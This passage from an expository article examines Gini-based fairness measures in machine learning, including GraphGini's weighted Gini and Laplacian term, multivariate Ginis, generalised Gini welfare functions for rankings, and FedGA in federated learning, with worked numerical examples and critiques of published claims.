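The weights make the coefficient depend on which person gets which value. Suppose applicants A and B are alike (similarity 1) and C resembles neither (similarity 0). The next table uses single scores instead of vectors to keep the arithmetic simple.

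| Scores of A, B and C | Ordinary Gini | Similarity-weighted Gini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.7, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.02 |

B and C swap scores between the first row and the second. The ordinary Gini stays the same, as anonymity requires, but the weighted one rises because two similar people now have very different scores. This departure from anonymity is sensible, since swapping two people's outcomes can affect fairness.

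The weighted Gini also violates the transfer principle. In the third row, A has given 0.1 to C, who is worse off, and the weighted Gini rises from 0 to 0.02 because A no longer matches B. The economists' arguments for the Gini coefficient therefore don't apply to this version. It is closer to the PUF measure for recommender systems, which also weights differences by similarity.

The weighted Gini's values are not comparable with ordinary Gini values either. In the Credit data set, fewer than 1% of pairs have any similarity by the network-based measure. If everyone had the same number of similar people, the weighted Gini could not exceed about 0.004, however unequal the embeddings were.

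### How GraphGini is trained

Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its weights in whatever direction lowers a number called the loss. That requires the loss to have a slope. Sirohi and colleagues argue that the Gini coefficient is unsuitable because an absolute difference has a kink where two values are equal. This is a weaker objection than it sounds, since many standard network units have the same kind of kink and train without difficulty. But it led them to replace the Gini with a smooth quantity, the Laplacian term:

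Tr(ZᵀLZ) = ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ S[i,j] · ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖₂²

Z is the table of embeddings, with one row per person. L is the Laplacian matrix, which has each person's total similarity to others on its diagonal and the negated pairwise similarities elsewhere. Tr adds up the diagonal of the resulting matrix. On the right-hand side, ‖·‖₂ is straight-line distance, so the term is a sum of squared distances weighted by similarity.

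Kang, He and colleagues (2020) introduced this term in *InFoRM* as a measure of individual unfairness. They started with a condition, similar to that of Dwork and colleagues, that the squared distance between two people's results may not exceed a constant divided by their similarity. Because this is hard to satisfy for every pair, they multiplied each pair's squared distance by its similarity, summed over all pairs, and limited the total.

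GraphGini's training then has four steps:

1. An ordinary graph neural network learns embeddings that predict the labels well.
2. A second network recalculates each person's embedding as a combination of their neighbours' embeddings. It learns how much attention to give each neighbour, and similarity affects these amounts.
3. The program computes three losses: the prediction error, the Laplacian term, and a penalty for differences between groups.
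4. It adjusts the second network to lower a weighted sum of the three losses, updates the weights of that sum, and repeats until the results settle.

The second loss has a minus sign in the paper, so minimising it would increase unfairness. This is presumably a misprint, because unfairness fell sharply in the experiments.

The third loss uses an unusual idea of group fairness. GraphGini requires an equal weighted Gini within each group, instead of equal acceptance rates or error rates. It measures disparity by dividing the larger of two groups' Ginis by the smaller. Suppose group A has scores of 0.8 and 0.4, group B has 0.2 and 0.1, and the members of each group are fully similar to each other. Both groups have a Gini of 0.167, so the ratio is 1, the ideal value, even though group A's average score is four times group B's.

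For training, the program replaces each group's Gini with its Laplacian term. If these terms are a and b, the penalty is (a − b)²/(ab), which is 0 when a and b are equal and grows as their ratio moves away from 1. Minimising this penalty doesn't always give a Pareto optimal result, in which no group could do better without another doing worse, although Sirohi and colleagues say it does. The penalty is 0 both when each group's term is 1 and when each is 10. Only the second loss, which counts everyone, favours the lower values.

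The weights of the three losses matter because the Laplacian term can be in the hundreds of thousands while the prediction error is close to 1. Earlier methods set these weights by hand for each data set. GraphGini uses GradNorm, an existing technique that compares each loss with its starting value and reduces the weight of any loss that is falling faster than the others.

### Results on three networks

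The Credit data set covers 30,000 people, linked by their payment activity, and the task is to predict who defaults. Income is a sample of 14,821 people from the Adult data set, and the task is to predict who is a high earner. Pokec-n comes from a social network, and the task is to predict users' field of work. The sensitive attribute is race for Income and age for the other two.

The most direct competitor is *GUIDE: Group Equality Informed Individual Fairness* (Song, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which also combines the Laplacian term with a ratio between groups. InFoRM uses only the Laplacian term. The next table gives averages over five runs with the simplest of three network designs. Similarity here means sharing many neighbours.

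| Data | Method | AUC | Laplacian term (thousands) | Group ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | No fairness method | 0.68 | 39.0 | 1.32 |
| | InFoRM | 0.68 | 2.4 | 1.46 |
| | GUIDE | 0.68 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| | GraphGini | 0.68 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Income | No fairness method | 0.77 | 369.1 | 1.29 |
| | InFoRM | 0.78 | 195.6 | 1.36 |
| | GUIDE | 0.73 | 33.2 | 1.00 |
| | GraphGini | 0.73 | 20.5 | 1.00 |
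| Pokec-n | No fairness method | 0.77 | 951.7 | 6.90 |
| | InFoRM | 0.77 | 230.5 | 6.62 |
| | GUIDE | 0.73 | 55.1 | 1.11 |
| | GraphGini | 0.74 | 27.6 | 1.00 |

GraphGini had the lowest Laplacian term on every data set and with all three network designs, between 20% and 89% below GUIDE's. It was about as accurate as GUIDE. Compared with using no fairness method, its AUC did not fall on Credit but fell by 0.03 to 0.04 on the other two data sets, where InFoRM's did not fall. Some differences are uncertain. On Pokec-n, for example, GUIDE's term had a standard deviation of 31 across the five runs, larger than the 27-point gap between its term and GraphGini's.

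Most of the improvement on Credit came from the automatic weighting, GradNorm. With fixed weights, GraphGini's Laplacian term was 1.82 thousand, close to GUIDE's 1.93 thousand. With GradNorm, it fell to 0.22 thousand, and the AUC stayed at 0.68.

The table contains no Gini coefficients. Both fairness columns come from the Laplacian term, so whether the results show a lower Gini depends on how that term relates to the Gini coefficient.

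### The claimed upper bound

Sirohi and colleagues state that the weighted Gini can never exceed the Laplacian term. If so, pushing the term down would eventually force the Gini down too. Two people are enough to disprove this. Let their embeddings be the single numbers 0.1 and 0.2, with a similarity of 1. The double sum counts their difference twice, so

G = (2 × 0.1) / (2 × 2 × 0.3) = 0.167

The Laplacian term is (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01, far below the Gini it should exceed.

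The published proof has two errors. It omits the number of people and the total length from the denominator of the Gini formula, and it treats a sum of distances as equal to the Laplacian term, which is a sum of squared distances. *On the Sensitivity of Individual Fairness* (He, Kang and colleagues, 2024) gives the identity with squared distances. Squaring makes a distance below 1 smaller, so the two sums can differ greatly.

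In large networks, the inequality usually holds anyway, but it is useless as a bound because the Laplacian term is in the hundreds or thousands, while the Gini is always below 1.

A valid bound does exist. Let c be the number of coordinates and W the sum of the similarities over all ordered pairs of different people. Two standard inequalities, one between the two kinds of length and the other known as Cauchy–Schwarz, give

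G ≤ √(2cW · Tr(ZᵀLZ)) / (2n Σᵢ ‖zᵢ‖₁)

For the two people above, the right-hand side is exactly 0.167. Unlike the other version, this one includes the total length of the embeddings, so lowering the Laplacian term lowers the bound only if the embeddings don't shrink at the same time.

The journal version, *GraphGini* (Sirohi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), claims in its abstract to prove rigorously that the Gini coefficient is more robust than measures based on the condition of Dwork and colleagues. The abstract doesn't mention the upper bound or a correction to it. Even if the Gini is more robust, a network trained on the Laplacian term doesn't necessarily gain that advantage.

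### Shrinking, rotating and shifting

The network that turns embeddings into predictions first computes weighted sums of their coordinates. Halving every embedding and doubling those weights leaves every prediction the same. Changing the weights can also offset a rotation of all the embeddings together, and adding a constant to each sum can offset a shift of every embedding by the same vector. A measure of unfairness should ignore all three changes, because nobody's outcome is different.

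The next table shows what happens for two fully similar people with embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1). The last column is a variant of the Gini that uses straight-line distance and length throughout.

| Change to both embeddings | New embeddings | Weighted Gini | Laplacian term | Straight-line Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Halve them | (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
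| Rotate them by 45 degrees | (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.35 |
| Add 1 to each coordinate | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 0.17 | 2.0 | 0.16 |

Halving every embedding leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged but cuts the Laplacian term to a quarter. This is a serious weakness in GraphGini's main results, which report only the Laplacian term. An engineer could match GraphGini's result on the Credit dataset by taking the network with no fairness method, dividing its embeddings by about 13 and multiplying the next layer's weights by the same factor, which would leave every prediction unchanged.

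Rotation halves the weighted Gini, although the straight-line distance between the two people stays at 1.41. The formula adds up coordinates separately, so its value depends on the direction of the axes. The axes have a meaning for income and wealth, but in most embeddings they are arbitrary, and a second training run on the same data may produce a rotated version of the first embedding. The straight-line Gini solves both this problem and the problem of length, but adding a constant still changes it.

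### Did the Gini itself fall?

A second experiment shows how much the difference between the two measures can matter. Sirohi and colleagues defined similarity by people's features, clustered people accordingly, and reported a Gini coefficient for each cluster. The next table gives the average of those Ginis for the simplest network design. Credit and Income had six clusters, and Pokec-n had eight.

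| Data | Method | AUC | Laplacian term (thousands) | Average cluster Gini | Highest / lowest cluster Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | No fairness method | 0.68 | 17.4 | 0.137 | 3.3 |
| | GUIDE | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.113 | 7.1 |
| | GraphGini | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.112 | 6.8 |
| Income | No fairness method | 0.77 | 111.0 | 0.288 | 1.8 |
| | GUIDE | 0.74 | 9.8 | 0.141 | 2.5 |
| | GraphGini | 0.78 | 6.9 | 0.134 | 2.4 |
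| Pokec-n | No fairness method | 0.77 | 859.7 | 0.218 | 4.8 |
| | GUIDE | 0.74 | 46.6 | 0.099 | 4.9 |
| | GraphGini | 0.74 | 26.2 | 0.091 | 6.0 |

GraphGini lowered the Gini by more than half on Income and Pokec-n. On Credit, the average Gini fell by only 18%, although the Laplacian term fell by 94%. In the third cluster, the Gini fell only from 0.265 to 0.259. If every distance had shrunk by the same factor and the embeddings had kept their length, the Gini would have fallen by about three quarters.

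Shorter embeddings are one likely explanation. Two others are that the largest distances shrank most, since squaring gives them more influence on the Laplacian term, and that people in different clusters moved closer together. Reporting the average embedding length would help distinguish these possibilities.

GraphGini's advantage over GUIDE is also much smaller on the Gini than on the Laplacian term. On Pokec-n, GraphGini's Laplacian term was 44% lower than GUIDE's, but its average Gini was only 8% lower. Across all three network designs, GraphGini had the lower Gini in 40 of 60 clusters.

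The results in the last column are worse for the group fairness goal, which was to make the Ginis of different groups equal. In this experiment the clusters served as the groups, and GraphGini's reported group ratio was a perfect 1.00 on all three data sets. Yet the gap between the highest and lowest Gini was wider than with no fairness method. The program had equalised the Laplacian terms without equalising the Ginis.

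### What would it mean to have more of an embedding?

A more basic problem is that dividing by the total length treats length as if it were income, but a person with a longer embedding doesn't necessarily get anything more. Correcting the bound and using straight-line distances wouldn't fix this.

Suppose a bank computes a credit score by subtracting the second coordinate of an applicant's embedding from the first. Applicants at (5, 5) and (1, 1) both score 0, so the bank treats them alike, but their Gini is 0.33. Applicants at (3, 1) and (1, 3) score 2 and −2, so one may get a loan that the other doesn't. Yet their Gini is lower, at 0.25, and their embeddings have the same length.

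*What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* argues that a definition of individual fairness should have a direction, such as an order on the possible decisions. For a loan applicant, approval is better than refusal, and a lower interest rate is better than a higher one. Embeddings have no such order until a later step uses them to produce an outcome that people want or want to avoid.

Distances between embeddings are still informative. If two people's embeddings are identical, their predictions must be too, so a weighted Gini of 0 is good evidence of equal treatment for pairs with a similarity above 0. Small distances also limit differences in predictions, provided the rest of the network doesn't magnify them. These are reasons to measure the distances, but not to divide them by total length, as the Gini does.

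Distances can be compared by rank instead of size. For each person, a program ranks the others by how similar their inputs are and again by how similar their results are, then checks whether the two rankings agree. *FairExpand* (2025) describes REDRESS, a method that takes this approach to avoid comparing absolute distances. *SaGIF* (2025), another method for graph neural networks, also reports a ranking score, NDCG@10, which covers the top ten places. Halving all embeddings doesn't change which ones are closest, so it can't improve this score. But a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps are. If all predictions lie between 0.500 and 0.501, the order can be wrong without harming anyone.

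PyTorch Geometric, a widely used library for graph neural networks, includes a different Gini for vectors. Its function *torch_geometric.nn.functional.gini* computes a Gini across the numbers in each row of a table and then averages over the rows. If each row is one person's embedding, the result measures how concentrated the embeddings are in a few coordinates, but it doesn't compare people. Two people with the same embedding, (1, 0), get the maximum of 1, while two people with different embeddings, (1, 1) and (3, 3), get 0. The function is useful for encouraging sparse vectors.

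### Multivariate Ginis from statistics

Statisticians had extended the Gini to several quantities per person long before, mainly to study people who differ in income, health and education at once. Gleb Koshevoy and Karl Mosler proposed two versions in 1997. The first, as given in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), starts from the average straight-line distance between people:

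M = Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖₂ / (2n²d)

Here aᵢ lists person i's amounts of d different goods. M doesn't change under rotation or when everyone receives the same additional amounts, but it does depend on the units. An analyst can remove the units by dividing the amounts of each good by their mean before computing M. With a single good, this gives the ordinary Gini coefficient.

For embeddings, dividing each coordinate by its mean again makes the index depend on the choice of axes and leaves it undefined when a mean is 0. For the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), both coordinates have a mean of 0.5, and the index is 0.35. After a 45-degree rotation, the first coordinates are 0.71 and −0.71, so their mean is 0 and the index is undefined.

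The second version generalises the area under the Lorenz curve. Every possible group of people gives a point whose coordinates are the group's share of the population and its share of each good. With one good, these points fill a region between the Lorenz curve and its mirror image, and the area of that region is the Gini coefficient. With more goods, the region is a solid called a Lorenz zonoid, and its volume measures inequality. But if everyone has two goods in the same proportion, the solid is flat and its volume is 0, no matter how unequal people are. Koshevoy and Mosler therefore used an expanded volume. *Center-Outward Multiple-Output Lorenz Curves and Gini Indices* (2022) objects that their volume index loses the intuitive meaning of the ordinary Gini with two or more goods.

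A more recent index, from *Lorenz map, inequality ordering and curves based on multidimensional rearrangements* (2022), is easier to interpret. It lies between 0 and 1 under the paper's assumptions. For two goods, it equals the average of their ordinary Ginis if the amounts are independent, and it is higher if the same people have the most of both. This is useful for a bank that decides both credit limits and repayment periods, because the index reflects whether the same customers do badly on both. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* takes a similar approach to several kinds of harm from AI.

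All of these uses involve quantities whose values can clearly be ranked from better to worse. A multivariate Gini can also describe variety in quantities that have no such ranking. In *The robustness of the generalized Gini index*, Franciosi, Settepanella and Terni (2020) study one such index, a volume that measures how much the firms in an industry differ, and prove that estimates from large samples approach the true value. Applied to embeddings, such an index would show how much people's vectors differ, without implying that anyone has too little.

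### Measuring the predictions instead

For most audits, the simplest solution is to skip the embeddings and compare the final predictions. The Laplacian term still works because, as He and colleagues point out, it applies to any results in table form, including predicted probabilities. A probability has a fixed scale from 0 to 1, so shrinking or rotating it changes what the model predicts. If the prediction decides a loan, the auditor can also convert it into a benefit and compute an ordinary or weighted Gini.

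*A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026) describes widely used audits that compare each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours. Software such as AI Fairness 360 has helped to popularise these audits. However, an auditor has to repeat the test for each use of an embedding and can't test uses that nobody has thought of yet. A developer who releases embeddings for others to build on may therefore still want to check the distances between them, with the length fixed in advance.

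Measuring predictions leaves open the question of who counts as similar. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* is mainly about results that become unstable when the set of neighbours changes. The choice of similarity measure is an open problem according to He and colleagues, who also found that tampering with the similarities can damage a model's accuracy. For ranking tasks, their remedy reduced the sensitivity of the results to such changes by more than 99%, but a stable similarity measure can still be inappropriate.

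In GraphGini's main experiment, two users in Pokec-n count as similar if they have many of the same friends. Two people of the same age, education and interests who have no friends in common have a similarity of 0, so any difference in how the model treats them has no effect on the score. If older and younger users rarely share friends, the measure leaves out most comparisons between the two groups.

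## Training a model to lower its Gini

Unlike measuring the Gini coefficient of a finished model, training a model to lower its Gini changes how much people benefit, and some of the changes that lower it don't help anyone.

### Levelling down

Suppose a speech recogniser has an accuracy of 0.5 for one person and 0.9 for another, which gives a Gini of 0.14. If a new version has an accuracy of 0.45 for both, the Gini falls to 0, but both people are worse off. This is an extreme case of levelling down, which means reducing inequality by making better-off people worse off without helping anyone.

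*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) describes the same problem in methods that equalise rates between groups. Suppose a developer wants a model to have the same recall (the share of positive cases it finds) for two groups, while losing as little accuracy as possible. The mathematically optimal solution usually raises recall for the worse-served group and lowers it for the better-served one. Lowering recall harms people without directly benefiting anyone.

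A system can become perfectly equal by doing nothing. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible swap donors. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) points out that if nobody receives a kidney, all patients have the same zero chance of getting one. The paper counts this as a Gini of 0, so matching nobody minimizes the Gini.

Rewarding accuracy as well doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If a developer maximises mean accuracy minus c times the Gini, the speech recogniser scores 0.7 − 0.143c before the change and 0.45 after it. For any c above 1.75, training would favour the version that is worse for both people.

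### The mean times one minus the Gini

Economists address this by multiplying the mean by 1 minus the Gini, which gives a measure of welfare that Amartya Sen proposed in 1976. In the example, this measure falls from 0.7 × 0.857 = 0.6 to 0.45 × 1 = 0.45, so it correctly ranks the new version as worse.

To see why this works in general, take the sorted formula for the Gini, multiply it by the mean and subtract the result from the mean. With the smallest benefit first, this leaves

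μ(1 − G) = Σᵢ (2n − 2i + 1)xᵢ / n²

For two people, the weights are 3/4 for the worse-off and 1/4 for the better-off, so values of 0.5 and 0.9 give a total of 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6. For four people, the weights are 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which Creedy used to interpret the Gini. Every weight is positive, so a gain for anyone raises the total and levelling down lowers it. The weights also decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off, so a transfer from a better-off to a worse-off person raises the total.

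*Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (Tu, Adulyasak and Delage, 2026) lists four properties that make a fairness measure suitable as a training target. First, it should never fall when someone gains and nobody loses. Second, it should be concave, so that averaging two distributions never gives a lower score than the average of their scores. Third, it should not depend on who gets which benefit. Fourth, if everyone gets the same amount, it should equal that amount. The mean benefit multiplied by (1 − Gini) has all four properties, while (1 − Gini) alone has only the third.

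The small-sample correction weakens the protection slightly. With the corrected Gini, the weights are proportional to n − i, so the best-off person has a weight of 0. Raising or lowering that person's benefit then has no effect on the training objective, as long as they remain the best-off. With only two people, the corrected measure is the lower of the two benefits.

### From the average to the worst-off person

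The economist John Weymark generalised this idea in 1981 by letting the analyst choose the weights. A generalised Gini welfare function is a weighted sum of sorted benefits that gives worse-off people larger weights:

W = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,  with w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0

Equal weights give the average benefit, and putting all the weight on the first person gives the benefit of the worst-off. The Gini's weights lie between these extremes. In the next table, the weights add up to 1, and "halving" means that each person counts half as much as the person just below them.

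| Benefits of four people | Gini | Equal weights | Gini weights | Halving weights | All weight on the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | 0.36 | 7.00 | 4.50 | 3.93 | 1 |
| 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.21 | 6.00 | 4.75 | 4.47 | 3 |
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |

The first row scores best with equal weights, the second with the Gini and with halving weights, and the third in the last column. The plain Gini is the same for the last two rows, although everyone in one has four times as much as their counterpart in the other.

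Maximin, the rule that puts all the weight on the worst-off person, has a similar flaw. It scores the first and last rows equally, even though three people are far better off in the first. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) rejects maximin for this kind of reason and prefers leximin, which compares the worst-off people first, breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, and so on. According to *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a generalised Gini function approaches leximin as each weight becomes vastly larger than the next. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists a simpler fix, which is to give everyone above the worst-off a small positive weight.

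The Gini weights guarantee little to the worst-off. Suppose a clinic has one treatment, which would give Ann a benefit of 0.2 or Ben a benefit of 0.8. If it chooses by lottery and gives Ann an 80% chance, both have an expected benefit of 0.16, so the weighted sum is also 0.16. If it treats Ben, the sum is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, which is higher even though Ann gets nothing. The lottery would score higher only if the weight on the worse-off person were above 0.8 instead of 0.75. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) proves more generally that the Gini function always has an optimal allocation in which people who gain less from a resource end up with no more benefit than people who gain more.

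Helping the worst-off and lowering the Gini often go together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics*, show this with an upper limit on the Gini of L groups of users. If m is the average benefit of the worst-off group and μ is the mean over all groups, their limit is equivalent to

G ≤ (1 − 1/L)(1 − m/μ)

With four groups, a mean of 0.6 and a worst-off group at 0.3, the Gini can't exceed 0.375. Raising the worst-off group to 0.45 without changing the mean halves that limit. But lowering the mean to 0.4 while leaving the worst-off group at 0.3 also halves it. Wang and colleagues sensibly evaluate recommenders by both the Gini and the average benefit.

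### Lorenz efficiency

Recommenders have to balance the interests of users, who want relevant lists, and item suppliers, who want exposure. *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) proposes a definition of fair rankings that rules out levelling down on either side.

Training can use the generalised Lorenz curve, which plots the total amount held by the worst-off people instead of their share. For two people with accuracies of 0.5 and 0.9, the curve has heights of 0.5 and 1.4. If both accuracies are 0.45, the heights are 0.45 and 0.9, which are lower at both points. The ordinary Lorenz curve ranks the equal pair higher because it divides by the total.

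A set of rankings is Lorenz-efficient if no other possible set would raise the generalised Lorenz curve of users or items at any point without lowering one of the curves at another. When total exposure is fixed, levelling down cannot happen on the item side, because any exposure one item loses goes to another. The total benefit to users is not fixed, so a system can make users more equal by giving some of them worse recommendations.

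To find Lorenz-efficient rankings, Do and colleagues maximised additive welfare functions. These apply a curve with diminishing returns, such as a logarithm, to each person's benefit and add up the results. A parameter α sets how much extra weight the worse-off receive, and a lower α gives them more. Do and colleagues proved that maximising any such function gives a Lorenz-efficient ranking if returns are strictly diminishing for both sides.

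Penalizing inequality can hurt even the worst-off users. Do and colleagues considered services such as dating apps, where users are also the items being recommended. They constructed a case in which increasing the penalty on the standard deviation of users' benefits eventually drives every user's benefit to 0.

They also simulated friend recommendations for about 13,000 Twitter users. As the inequality penalty approached strict equality, it could no longer help the worst-off and only reduced other users' benefit. Their own method could also greatly reduce the total benefit. Lowering α from 1 to −5 raised the total benefit of the worst-off tenth from 120 to 280, but the total for all users fell from about 17,000 to 6,400. Few people would choose a setting that extreme.

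They compared methods that gave the worst-off tenth of users the same benefit. The welfare method had a higher Gini than the inequality penalty because other users received more. Choosing the method with the lower Gini would have given many people worse recommendations without helping the worst-off tenth.

### Optimising through a sort

Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, replaced the additive functions with generalised Gini functions. They maximise

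(1 − λ) × W(users' benefits) + λ × W(items' exposure)

where each side has its own weights and λ sets the balance between them. With equal weights for users and evenly decreasing weights for items, this trades the total benefit of users against the Gini of exposure. Their item weights for four items are 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4, which are not quite proportional to 7, 5, 3 and 1. The difference doesn't matter here, because with a fixed total exposure both sets of weights rank distributions exactly as the Gini does.

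A Gini-based function is hard to optimise because it sorts people by benefit and weights them by rank. If two people have nearly the same benefit, a tiny change can swap their ranks and therefore their weights. The function has a kink at every tie, and a method that promotes equality keeps producing ties. To deal with these kinks, Sirohi and colleagues train GraphGini on a different quantity, the Laplacian term, while Do and Usunier smooth the Gini itself.

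The smoothed version, called a Moreau envelope, blends the weights of people whose benefits are close. Suppose two people have weights of 3/4 and 1/4, and β is the amount of smoothing. If their benefits are equal, each person has a weight of 1/2. If their benefits differ by β/4, the weights are 5/8 and 3/8, and if they differ by β/2 or more, the weights remain 3/4 and 1/4. Computing the blended weights for any number of people takes little more time than sorting their benefits.

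The algorithm then has four steps:

1. It gives each user a list of the items they are predicted to like best.
2. It computes every user's benefit and every item's exposure, and from these the blended weights.
3. For each user, it scores every item by adding two terms: the item's value to the user times the user's weight, and the item's own weight. It multiplies the terms by 1 − λ and λ and puts the items with the highest scores at the top of a new list.
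4. It mixes the new lists with the earlier ones, reduces β and returns to step 2.

The result is a lottery over lists for each user, and an item's exposure is its expected exposure under those lotteries.

A simpler version of the algorithm without smoothing got stuck below the best achievable value on music data from Last.fm. On the MovieLens film ratings, it reached the best value but took longer than the smoothed version. The smoothed algorithm still needed more rounds than the additive method, with 5,000 compared to 1,000 on Last.fm and 50,000 compared to 5,000 on MovieLens.

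### Gini weights against additive functions

Do and Usunier tested the method on about 2,000 Last.fm users and 2,500 artists, on 15,000 MovieLens users and 15,000 films, and on the Twitter task. They varied λ to plot the trade-off between two goals, much as Howard and colleagues plotted accuracy against fairness for face recognition.

On Last.fm, the Gini weights achieved the best trade-off between users' total benefit and the Gini of exposure. The alternatives included a penalty on the standard deviation and FairRec, which guarantees each item a minimum exposure. When the user weights were concentrated on the worst-off 25% or 50%, the method also achieved a better trade-off than the additive functions between those users' benefit and the Gini of exposure. The MovieLens results were similar. On Twitter, the additive functions and the standard deviation penalty did nearly as well as the Gini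 weights.

These results show that the algorithm works, but not that its outcomes are fairer. Do and Usunier say they expected their method to win because each test used the criterion it optimised. In the 2021 study, the penalty on the standard deviation became the best method when the researchers measured inequality by the standard deviation. All the tests also treated predicted preferences as the truth, so they don't show how well any method serves people whose tastes the system predicts badly.

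A stronger argument for generalised Gini functions is Do and Usunier's proof that they can produce any Lorenz-efficient set of rankings, given the right weights. The additive family, with one α for users and another for items, misses some of these sets. The weights are also easy to interpret, because a developer can put extra weight on, say, the worst-off quarter.

One advantage of additive functions is that whether a change to two people's benefits counts as an improvement depends only on those two people. With rank weights, it can also depend on what others have, even if their benefits stay the same. Suppose a change moves two people from 2 and 8 to 3 and 6. If two others have 1 each, the change raises the sum with weights of 7, 5, 3 and 1 from 26 to 27. If the others have 9 and 10, it lowers the sum from 91 to 88. The sum of logarithms rises in both cases. This dependence on other people's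 benefits seems a defect in the Gini weights if fairness depends on how much each person has, though someone who cares about relative position could accept it.

### FedGA

*FedGA* uses the Gini during federated learning as well as to measure the result. Each round has four steps:

1. Each client tests the shared model on its own validation data, trains a copy and sends back the copy and the accuracy.
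2. The server computes the Gini of the accuracies, with the small-sample correction.
3. It compares the average Gini over recent rounds with the average over the rounds before. While the Gini is still falling quickly, the server weights the copies by how much data each client has, as the standard method FedAvg does.
4. Once the fall slows to below a set threshold, the server gives more weight to clients with low accuracy.

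To set these weights, the server divides each client's error rate by the sum of all the error rates, multiplies the result by a strength setting, takes the exponential and rescales the results so that the weights add up to 1. For three clients with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, a strength of 1 gives weights of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.43, and a strength of 5 gives 0.06, 0.17 and 0.77.

The Gini therefore determines only when the reweighting starts. The weights come from the error rates, so FedGA never directly rewards a lower Gini, which reduces the risk of levelling down. But the effect of the strength setting depends on the number of clients. If half of 100 clients have an accuracy of 0.9 and half have 0.4, even a strength of 10 gives the less accurate clients only 15% more weight than the others.

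The experiments used the image data sets CIFAR-10 and Office-Caltech-10, as well as several synthetic data sets. Clients had different mixtures of labels in CIFAR-10 and different kinds of images in Office-Caltech-10. The baselines were FedAvg and seven other methods, including FedGini, an earlier method that times its intervention by how much the model's parameters are changing. The next table gives averages over five runs and includes a version of FedGA that reweights clients from the first round.

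| Data | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served 10% of clients | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FedGA from the first round | 58.9% | 34.7% | 0.129 |
| | FedGA | 59.8% | 38.9% | 0.109 |
| Synthetic | FedAvg | 64.5% | 0.0% | 0.325 |
| | FedGini | 81.0% | 31.8% | 0.151 |
| | FedFV | 83.5% | 39.6% | 0.128 |
| | FedGA from the first round | 83.9% | 41.0% | 0.123 |
| | FedGA | 84.0% | 43.1% | 0.120 |

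On CIFAR-10, FedGA raised accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients to 38.9%, from 30.6% with FedAvg. On the synthetic data, it greatly improved both the average and the worst accuracy compared with FedAvg. The best-served tenth stayed at 100%, so the lower Gini did not come from reducing their accuracy. FedGA's lead over FedFV, which reduces conflicts between clients' updates, is less certain because the 3.5-point difference for the worst-served clients is smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which is about 6 points for FedGA and 7 for FedFV.

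Waiting before reweighting helped most on CIFAR-10. The comparison on Office-Caltech-10, which has only four clients, shows why a lower Gini needs a closer look. These are the accuracies with ResNet-18, one of the two networks tested.

| Version | Caltech | DSLR | Amazon | Webcam | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting from the first round | 58.8% | 64.4% | 68.8% | 77.6% | 0.075 |
| Reweighting later | 58.4% | 68.8% | 70.5% | 75.3% | 0.067 |

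The Gini fell because the two middle clients gained and the best-served one lost. The worst-served client also lost slightly, though that may be chance, so the lower Gini does not mean that this client did better.

More intervention was not always better either. On most data sets, the Gini first fell and then rose again as the strength setting increased.

### Expected benefits and lotteries

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and its decisions may affect several people over time. Tu and colleagues apply fairness functions, including generalised Gini functions, to the expected earnings of taxi drivers in a simulation calibrated with New York trip records. The program sets prices, moves taxis between areas and matches them with passengers.

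The problem is provably much simpler if the drivers are interchangeable. The platform can find the plan with the best combination of its own reward and the drivers' average earnings, then assign the roles in the plan at random. Every driver then has the same expected earnings, so the Gini of expected earnings is 0, without lowering the average. The result doesn't cover drivers who differ in ways that affect their earnings, and many disputes about fairness begin with such differences.

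It also depends on measuring expected earnings. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two drivers a fare worth 1 and the other nothing. Both expect 0.5, so with weights of 3/4 and 1/4 the welfare of their expected earnings is 0.5. The welfare of their actual earnings is 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which adjusts an already trained program towards a generalised Gini objective, uses expected returns and argues that averaging the welfare of each outcome can't ensure fairness. Using expected returns is reasonable for thousands of small fares, where luck evens out, but a person who loses a lottery for a single kidney or mortgage gets nothing beyond the fair chance.

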